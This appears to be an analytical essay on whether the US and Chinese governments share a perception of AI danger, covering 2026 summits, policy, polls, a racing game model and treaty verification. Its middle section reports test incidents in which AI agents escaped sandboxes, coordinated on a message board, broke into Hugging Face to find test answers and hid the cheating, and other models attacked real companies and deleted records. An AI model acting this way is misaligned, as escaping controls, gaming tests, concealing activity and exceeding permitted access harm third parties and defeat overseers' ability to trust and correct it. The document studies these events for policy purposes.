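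Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is consistent with what Xi said and with the Lima statement. But at Lima both governments published the same commitment about one well-defined decision, while the details of the Shenzhen understanding come from an American official's television interview. The dispute over the term "super intelligence" showed that the White House may announce an agreement that Beijing does not repeat. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

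Compliance would be very hard to verify. In 1972 each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target. Even an inspector sitting beside the officer might not be able to tell whether he was considering the computer's recommendation or simply approving it. For now the understanding can work only as the Lima statement does, if each military already wants to keep humans involved.

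### How Chinese officials and experts describe the danger

Chinese leaders have spoken of keeping AI under human control since at least October 2023, when Xi's government published its first global AI governance plan. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called human control of AI a responsibility of the two leading AI powers, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared developing AI to driving and said that nobody could accelerate with confidence without good brakes. A safety framework issued by a Chinese standards committee in 2024 lists loss of control over advanced AI as a risk.

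Some Chinese scientists are more explicit. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yao and several colleagues joined Hinton and Bengio in warning that humanity might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Yao also has some standing with the leadership, since Xi sent him a letter of praise that June. These scientists form an expert community of the kind Adler describes, and its members on both sides of the Pacific agree about a danger that would harm both countries.

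But "human control" can mean several things. A scientist may worry that a machine will resist its operators, while a party official may worry about who operates it. China's 2023 rules for public chatbots require their output to reflect "core socialist values", and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When Xi speaks of AI's security risks, he could mean runaway machines, foreign hackers, unrest at home or all three. American officials also use "safety" loosely, and under Trump many have preferred to speak of security.

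The Chinese government also describes exclusion from AI as a danger that the American government does not recognise. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a journalist asked Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service (2026). In September, according to Xinhua, Guo had said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States. China has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

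China has an interest in making these arguments, since a country subject to export controls would prefer rules that give everyone access. The arguments may still be sincere, but American officials who know about Gromyko's 1946 proposal have a reason to be wary.

### Whether the two governments fear the same danger

The administration's opposition to global rules, which Kratsios expressed at the United Nations, is limited evidence against a shared perception of danger, because a president can reject a world regulator and still want an understanding with his main rival. Nixon and Brezhnev negotiated limits on their missiles privately, outside the United Nations, and Trump has now accepted three rounds of AI diplomacy with Xi in a year.

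New chip restrictions are also ambiguous. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the restrictions as fresh friction just before the summit. Cold War governments also competed while they negotiated, and McGuire argues that tighter export controls would not prevent cooperation on safety. The restrictions may matter more for how Chinese officials interpret American warnings about AI. If the US is also trying to stop China from obtaining the technology, those officials have a reason to suspect that the warnings are a tactic.

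Trump's own statements matter more, because they concern what he would give up. In September he agreed to the warning channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Berkowitz, he has also said that the main thing in AI is to beat China. A president who saw the technology itself as a grave danger to his country might still want to win the race, but he would probably also look for precautions that both sides could take.

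After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. If each government sees the other's AI as the danger, both could be badly frightened without sharing a threat perception in the sense that matters for arms control.

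Both governments have reason to fear some narrower dangers, such as criminals using AI to attack their banks and power stations, or one government mistaking the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. The September agreement fits these fears well. Xi has spoken in general terms about the larger danger of losing control of AI altogether, and some of China's leading scientists have spoken about it more specifically. The American president, by contrast, has shown more concern about losing the AI race.

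The evidence is thinnest on what each side believes about the other's fears. Historians know about Eisenhower's talk with Zhukov because both governments kept records and later opened them. No comparable record of the 2026 meetings is public, so Trump and Xi may have said more to each other in private than they have to reporters. But Chinese officials heard the Biden administration speak of catastrophic risk in 2023 and its successor dismiss the subject in Paris fifteen months later, so they have little reason to assume that any American view of the danger will survive a change of president.

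## AI incidents and warnings, and what they have changed

In 2021 Chesterman wrote that AI had given people no visceral evidence of its destructive power. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, considers this the most visceral demonstration to date of how people might lose control of advanced AI, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The break-in injured nobody, so it was a warning event and not a catastrophe. Several other warning events came to light that year, and together they allow a first test of whether warnings change what companies and governments do.

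### Mythos and the American government

Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos described a capability rather than an attack, but it seems to have influenced the American government more than any later accident did. In early May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that Mythos was apparently a "gamechanger", because the administration was now considering a government review of new models before their release.

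An executive order of 2 June created a "voluntary framework" for such models, but by September the government had still not published its terms. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, says the framework amounts to a secret licensing system. Export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic in June took Mythos and a related model off the market for weeks, and OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Sixteen months before the order, the same administration had gone to Paris to talk about AI's opportunities. However, the framework exempts the open models that Chinese companies publish, so it restrains only American developers.

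Chinese officials were alarmed too. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He wanted China to strengthen its own AI security. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. Some of this concern predates Mythos. A 2025 version of China's AI safety framework described a sudden leap in a system's intelligence, after which the system might seek resources and power.

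### Break-ins during tests

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It had switched off safeguards that its public products have and had tried to cut the test machines off from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, and two days later it acknowledged what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's models had taken a limited amount of private data and many access credentials. They had also used a few accounts on other companies' services, but OpenAI's own customers lost nothing.

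Chris Painter, who heads the testing organisation METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, meaning copies of its models that work by themselves, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). By his account, roughly 1,200 of them joined a message board that agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They spent days trying to hide their cheating. Some other agents read the board and refused to join in, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and that the break-in did not improve their scores.

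The news led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July it reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, and in August it found a fourth incident. In all four cases the models had been told they had no internet access, but a testing partner had left the connection open by mistake.

The most serious case involved Mythos 5, a later version of the model announced in April. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the scenario.

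Meta disclosed a similar case on 6 August, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. A Chinese model was also involved in an incident in August, when Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Dangerous AI or careless testing

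Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sorts the early reactions to the Hugging Face attack into three groups. Enthusiasts, including the head of Hugging Face, marvelled at what the models could do. People who worry about human extinction were also impressed, and found the models' abilities frightening. Many security professionals blamed the humans. One of them, Dan Guido, called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off."

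Klonick, a law professor, sides with the security professionals. She argues that OpenAI's account also served as an advertisement, because attributing the escape to the model's brilliance sounds better than attributing it to the company's carelessness. She also thinks the explanation affects the law, because people who believe the machine is unstoppable will want a kill switch, while those who believe the company was careless will want audits, mandatory incident reports and liability for damage.

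She wrote a week after the first disclosure, and later evidence supports both explanations. OpenAI admitted in August that a team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted it more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence of carelessness. But the models also found previously unknown flaws, cooperated without permission and hid their activity, and nobody had told them to do any of this.

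In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had believed the real internet was part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Klonick's suspicion of corporate boasting applies less well here, because admitting to a reckless product is much more uncomfortable for a company than blaming an operational failure.

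Which explanation is right also matters to a rival government. A company's own country can deal with a badly configured test, but if capable models tend to behave like this under pressure, an accident in an American laboratory could reach Chinese networks, and one in a Chinese laboratory could reach American networks.

### Warnings that few people noticed

The Hugging Face attack was neither the first of its kind nor the most harmful. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, lists earlier incidents that should have caused more alarm than they did.

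| Date | What happened | How far the news travelled |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of several operations | Front pages, then a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims | Little coverage |
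| April 2026 | Mythos escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction | A passage in a 244-page technical document |
| July 2026 | A security firm identified what it considers the first extortion attacker run by AI from start to finish | Specialist publications |

According to the essay, the July incidents got attention because the companies themselves said they mattered, whereas small security firms had reported the Mexican thefts. Similarly, Hersey's 1946 article drew more attention to Hiroshima's victims than the government's earlier survey had. But the Mexican thefts also involved a human thief, so people could treat them as ordinary crime with better tools, while at Hugging Face there was no criminal to blame.

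The PHP emergency in October resembled the Mexican case in this respect. The Next Web reported that the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, the only successful attacks SC Media UK had heard of were on decoy machines that a researcher had set up to attract them.

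Website operators were the most alarmed, and their obvious remedy was to install the fix. The episode can support almost any view of AI. It shows that models can find flaws in software that much of the world depends on, but in this case they found them for the defenders, and the feared wave of attacks had not come by late October.

### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work. OpenAI paused one stage of training on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. The company now requires staff who receive a severe alert to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training a second time by late September.

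Anthropic paused its riskiest training exercises for several weeks and suspended outside security tests of unreleased models. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must now check that the test environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model what it may not do. Both companies also agreed to let METR investigate.

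On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, and over 1,300 had signed by September. They saw a real risk that AI would soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, because AI systems increasingly do the work of building their successors. They asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not propose how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it was already choosing to put safety before speed, but distinguished this from pacing the whole industry, which would need governments and some means of verification.

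Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models do what people intend).

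The delay is a weak example of a warning changing behavior, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. It is also short, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A company that waits alone can lose customers to its rivals without making the world much safer, which is why Amodei and the employees want governments involved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies design for their own benefit.

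### What Congress and the White House did

Within a day of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the first bill in response (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and maintain the ability to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee summoned OpenAI for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

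ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reported separate inquiries from Democratic and Republican senators in September. One came from Josh Hawley, a Republican, who called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, Hawley summarised his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California to stop the company's agents from entering other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit baseless.

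In October the chairman of an important House committee said he supported a kill switch, and the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, found many competing proposals, and the main Senate proposal was still far from agreement.

Much of this would not have prevented the July incidents, which happened inside companies before any release. Klonick says most existing and proposed rules do not apply in that setting. CSET's *Helen Toner* (2026) summarises a similar argument, that tests before release are not enough when companies already use advanced models internally. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and the kill switch bill would have helped OpenAI only after OpenAI noticed it.

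### Public opinion

Recent polls show that Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. The "somewhat concerned" group can include people who think about the subject only when a pollster asks.

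Neither question asked people to rank AI against jobs or prices. In October 1945 polls, most Americans wanted an agreement never to use atomic bombs in war, but hardly any named the bomb as the main problem of the coming year. Concern about AI may likewise be widespread but a low priority. The autumn polls also cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers would have to describe an incident to some people and not to others, as they have done with nuclear strikes, and compare the answers.

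In a 32-country survey in 2026, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. In another Ipsos survey, taken two years before the break-ins and cited in Stanford's 2025 *AI Index Report*, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. These are attitudes to everyday products, and people who like a chatbot can still fear where the technology is going.

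The Chinese public also has fewer ways to pressure its leaders. The investor Kevin Xu told AFP that the safety problems are much the same in both countries, but in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*). If warnings change Chinese policy, they will probably do so through officials such as Chen.

### Do warnings help?

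"These are our warning shots," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators in September. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Many people who work on AI safety have long expected that a serious but survivable incident would make governments regulate AI. The Center for American Progress saw signs of this in 2026, describing the Trump administration as "mugged by reality".

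Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture very much* (2022) that an AI accident would probably not change governments' behavior much. Covid-19 had killed millions of people, yet governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Far less money depends on that research than on AI, so he saw little reason to expect a better response to an AI accident. Others who share his pessimism think governments would explain an incident away, or conclude that they must build more powerful AI before their rivals do.

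The comparison with Covid has weakened a little. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, affected one country and did not ban privately funded work.

The events of 2026 support Soares more on relations between rivals than on domestic policy. At the September hearing, two senators from different parties answered the warnings by talking about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Bessent had said almost the same on 8 September. When reporters asked Trump about the companies' call for a coordinated slowdown, he said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-September he was also attacking Anthropic. Beijing rejected American calls to slow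 down.

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted the assumption behind Ernst's remark, asking why a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy. His doubt has some support. In May, before the break-ins, China issued guidelines telling developers to make sure they could detect and block improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines make Chinese caution at home more likely, but they don't show whether China would accept a joint limit on how fast it builds new models.

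Each government could also use the incidents to argue for what it already wanted. Hugging Face investigated the attack with an open Chinese model because the more restricted American ones proved less useful, which supports Beijing's case for open models. Chinese state television argued that the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic before asking China to restrict its own. DeLeo and colleagues observed the same habit in responses to school shootings.

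Domestic policy responses supported the hopeful side more than Soares would have predicted. Companies stopped profitable work, and a government hostile to regulation began to control the release of new models. But the government did so before the break-ins, in response to what Mythos could do. After the break-ins, Congress produced inquiries and bills but had reached no agreement by October. There is also little sign that the incidents themselves sped up the race, since the two companies most involved slowed down, at least briefly.

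A worse incident may have more effect than these small ones. But unless people who expect this say beforehand how much harm counts as serious, they can explain any failure to regulate by saying the incident was too small. Small incidents can also make people less afraid. A manager who reads that hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems and did little damage may reasonably conclude that the next break-in will be survivable too.

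Two Chinese specialists were more encouraging when AFP interviewed them in September. Brian Tse, who runs an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said that the incidents had helped make AI a higher priority for the government, although it still sees AI as a technology like electricity or the car, which regulation can manage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that both countries were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks", but that China suspects that talk of security is a way to hold back its technology. Both men work on AI safety or security and may hear more agreement than exists elsewhere.

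## What a shared perception of AI danger would require

By about 1955, American and Soviet leaders each knew that the other dreaded nuclear war. Nothing on the public record suggests that American and Chinese leaders have reached a similar understanding about AI, although officials in both countries were more worried in late 2026 than a year earlier. AI shares only a few of the features of nuclear weapons that helped the Cold War understanding form or later helped governments turn it into limits.

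Scholars have often compared AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web and found works on the first nuclear years, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different to compare. Hatz replies that many of the works do not depend on a close likeness. Some borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, some treat nuclear failures as warnings, and some cite the plans of 1946 to show that governments have taken drastic proposals seriously. Differences can also be useful, because they may explain why a nuclear remedy would fail for AI.

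### Eight conditions

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed the ways in which early nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI. States funded nuclear work and kept it secret, whereas companies develop AI and much of the research was public. AI already had great economic value, and newcomers could enter the field more cheaply. Its accident risks seemed "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic", and were probably harder to manage because AI, unlike a bomb, can learn and adapt. Checking compliance would be harder and would disrupt more industry. The countries negotiating in 1946 had also just fought a catastrophic war as allies and had seen what the bomb did to cities, but they knew less about each other than today's great powers do.

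Parts of this list are out of date. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos shows that AI development has become more secretive, and the risks sound less far-fetched after the break-ins of 2026. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the interests of today's great powers were less sharply opposed than those of the superpowers in the 1940s, which is harder to believe after four years of restrictions on chip exports.

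| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm with a clear cause | Two ruined cities, later fallout | Break-ins that did little damage, and a dispute over whether to blame the models or careless companies |
| Exposure of both sides | From the 1950s | Yes for loss of control and criminal misuse; unequal for attacks by one country's models on the other |
| Expert agreement across borders | Strong on what bombs do, slower on missile defences | Strong among some leading scientists, but no consensus on how likely or how near the danger is |
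| Belief that the rival is alarmed | By about 1955 | Little public evidence |
| A point beyond which more adds little | A secure ability to retaliate | None known |
| Verification | Satellites, later inspectors | Unsolved for models, more promising for chips |
| Developers | States | Mostly companies |
| Time | 18 years from Hiroshima to the test ban | Unknown, possibly only a few years |

AI may compare best with nuclear weapons on exposure to the danger. In 1945 the only country with the bomb was safe from it. Leading in AI doesn't protect a country from losing control of its AI, and the leader may be the most exposed because its models are the most capable. But a lead does protect against some other dangers, such as a rival's AI attacking the country's networks.

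Leaders also have to consider what would happen if they lost the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains very different conclusions about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor, doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker could never rehearse a strike on all of a rival's nuclear forces, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a country that fell far behind in AI could still deter an invasion and would have less reason to panic. But Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival to become able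 to destroy its nuclear forces might attack first.

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign author. However, AI researchers have no agreed unit for measuring danger. American and Soviet physicists both measured a bomb's yield in megatons and could work out what it would do to a city. Tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Two honest experts could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

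The lack of a plateau in the benefits of better AI is a more serious problem. Once a country could retaliate after any nuclear attack, another thousand warheads added little to its security, so it could accept a limit on its arsenal without losing much. The superpowers built far beyond that point anyway, so a plateau does not produce agreement by itself. But a country that stopped improving its AI while its rival continued might fall further behind every month. If superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage, countries would have even more reason to race.

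Because companies build most AI, a government has to control them before it can promise anything to a rival. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market. Companies also influence what governments believe. Mueller notes that firms looking for investors have good reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, and that the American government has relatively little say in the matter. Exaggeration can make AGI seem more dangerous, but it also makes it more tempting to build.

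Nobody knows how much time there is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many specialists now expect AGI within a decade. Some hope the leading country could use its lead to pause for safety work late in development. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, argues against relying on such a pause. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and Ord expects that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if secrecy were equally strict.

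### Danger from building

Governments feared a catastrophe that would come from using nuclear weapons rather than possessing them, so each could believe that building more would prevent it. Fear of a rival's nuclear weapons was often a reason to build them, as it was for the Soviet Union after Hiroshima and again after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to AGI: a rival might pull ahead, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of their future to systems far more intelligent than they are. They regard only the last as new. Developing AI could itself cause this loss of control, even if the system was a commercial product that nobody meant as a weapon. It could also happen before release, as the much smaller break-ins of 2026 did. A government that believed in this danger would have to count its own laboratories among the threats,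 and it could not deter the danger by building a larger model.

The fear of losing control gives each side its own reason to slow down, which is perhaps the best reason to hope that AI rivals could agree sooner than nuclear rivals did. But a full demonstration of the danger would be the catastrophe itself, so leaders would have to act on theory, experiments and minor incidents. Even leaders who accept the theory might still race. A government that thinks its rival is careless can tell itself that the world will be safer if it builds superintelligence first, and fear of AI would then drive the race much as fear of the bomb did.

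Fallout is the closest nuclear parallel to AI danger, since it came from developing the weapons. The superpowers responded by banning the tests that spread it and continuing to test underground. Governments might likewise forbid, say, testing dangerous AI models on machines connected to the internet. That would prevent some accidents, but it would not help if the finished model were the danger.

### An illustrative model

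A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why each side's belief about the other matters so much. Two governments must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Let *p* be the chance, as a government perceives it, that racing by either side ends in catastrophe, and let *L* be the loss, which falls on both. The expected loss is then *pL*. Each government's payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
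|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | −*pL* |
| It races | 5 − *pL* | 1 − *pL* |

Winning the race alone is worth 5, sharing slower and safer progress is worth 3, a tied race is worth 1, and being left behind is worth 0.

If the rival races, a government does better by racing too, because it bears the same risk either way and at least keeps up. If the rival shows restraint, racing is still better when *pL* is below 2, because 5 − *pL* is then more than 3. In that case each government races whatever the other does, and each gets 1 − *pL* instead of the 3 it would get if both showed restraint.

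When *pL* is above 2, a government would rather restrain if it could be sure that its rival would too. Suppose it thinks the rival will restrain with probability *q*. Restraining is worth 3*q* − (1 − *q*)*pL* on average, and racing is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) − *pL*. Restraint is at least as good when

*q* ≥ 1/(*pL* − 1)

At *pL* = 3, the government must think its rival is at least 50 percent likely to show restraint, but 25 percent is enough at *pL* = 5. A more frightened government needs less trust, but it always needs some. It does not have to think catastrophe is likely, since a 0.5 percent chance of a loss of 1,000 also makes *pL* equal to 5.

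Alarm on one side is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose one government puts *pL* at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The second will race in any case. If the first knows this, it expects −5 from restraint and −4 from racing, so it races too, despite its fear. Both governments also race if each puts *pL* at 5 but believes that the other puts it at 1. Even if each knows that the other shares its fear, each may still race because it expects the other to.

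Verification can help by raising *q*. Making it less bad to be left behind can also help, which might happen if nuclear weapons still protected the loser or the winner had promised to share the benefits. If being left behind were worth slightly more than 1, any government with *pL* above 2 would hold back regardless of what its rival did. But an unworried rival would still race and could still cause the catastrophe.

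The model assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a lone racer created only half the expected loss, a government that put *pL* above 4 for a two-sided race would hold back whatever its rival did, because its own project would add so much to the danger. The model also leaves out third countries, companies, partial limits, the risk of war, and the possibility that a government thinks it would build AI more safely than its rival. It treats the decision as a single choice, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond. A fuller model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, which Hatz describes, suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

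### What inspectors could check

An AI treaty would face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections, where the information that proves compliance may also help an attacker. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is a particularly bad case and place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so a government can hide weapons work behind ordinary business. AI is also used in so much of the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would learn far more than they needed to. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but someone who examined an advanced AI model might see the algorithms, the training data and how soldiers and companies used it.

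Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a "cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, through separate hardware, isolated networks or hidden digital marks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Governments have made weapons easier to recognise before, though unintentionally. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos while the rockets stayed above ground.

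The cartel could make it easier to limit autonomous weapons, but it would do little about loss of control. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a commercial developer, so a mark on military systems would not have stopped them.

Baker would have inspectors check chips, which are physical objects. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, and a mechanism built into each chip might help show whether a developer had followed the rules during a training run, without exposing its data or software. One possible rule would require developers to stop training any large model that reached an agreed score on a test of cyberattack skill.

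Baker's optimism rests partly on the nuclear record. He examined the inspection systems for treaties that prevent the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban tests. The strongest system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure, although some violations may have gone undetected. These systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends that governments start with a limited scheme for AI that they could quickly extend if they became more worried. They might have to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. By his rough estimate, the inspections themselves would cost no more than those that countries accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

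But when Baker wrote in 2023, researchers still had to develop chip mechanisms that were secure, private and cheap enough. If they fail, the objection about the dead zone applies to chips as well, because the same data centres do commercial and military work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It concedes that governments will not adopt the treaty immediately and, like Baker, proposes to build up to it in stages.

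Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that it becomes more useful gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. Above all, AI has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have taken restricted chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a model needs. Horowitz and Kahn would rather improve existing bodies that set industry standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

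Nobody can probably lock up AI permanently, but that is a weaker argument against temporarily limiting the few largest training projects, which need the most chips. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that nuclear-style rules may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he suggests the rules for genetic engineering as a better model. The aviation model is limited because regulators learn from crashes, and a complete loss of control over AI might leave nobody to investigate it.

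The two governments could begin by developing inspection methods together. Bucknall and colleagues examined how joint safety research might backfire, for example by helping a rival improve its models, leaking secrets or giving the rival a chance to plant hidden flaws. They concluded that verification was among the more suitable subjects for joint research. American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Ding's history of coded locks suggests that a method is easiest to share when an expert can explain it without revealing details of the weapon itself.

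### Stability, sabotage or speed

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what each would gain from restraint. They also warn that a plan which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rival, as the American plan of 1946 did to Moscow. This fits the Cold War history, in which American and Soviet negotiators took years to develop a fairly precise shared idea of nuclear stability. AI has no equivalent yet, and the talks on it have barely started. A definition of AI stability would have to cover at least how large a lead is tolerable and which kinds of training would alarm the other side.

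In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on the threat that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", and *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as an analogue of mutual assured destruction. The scheme is attractive because it only requires each government to fear the other's success, not to trust the other or believe that humans could lose control of AI.

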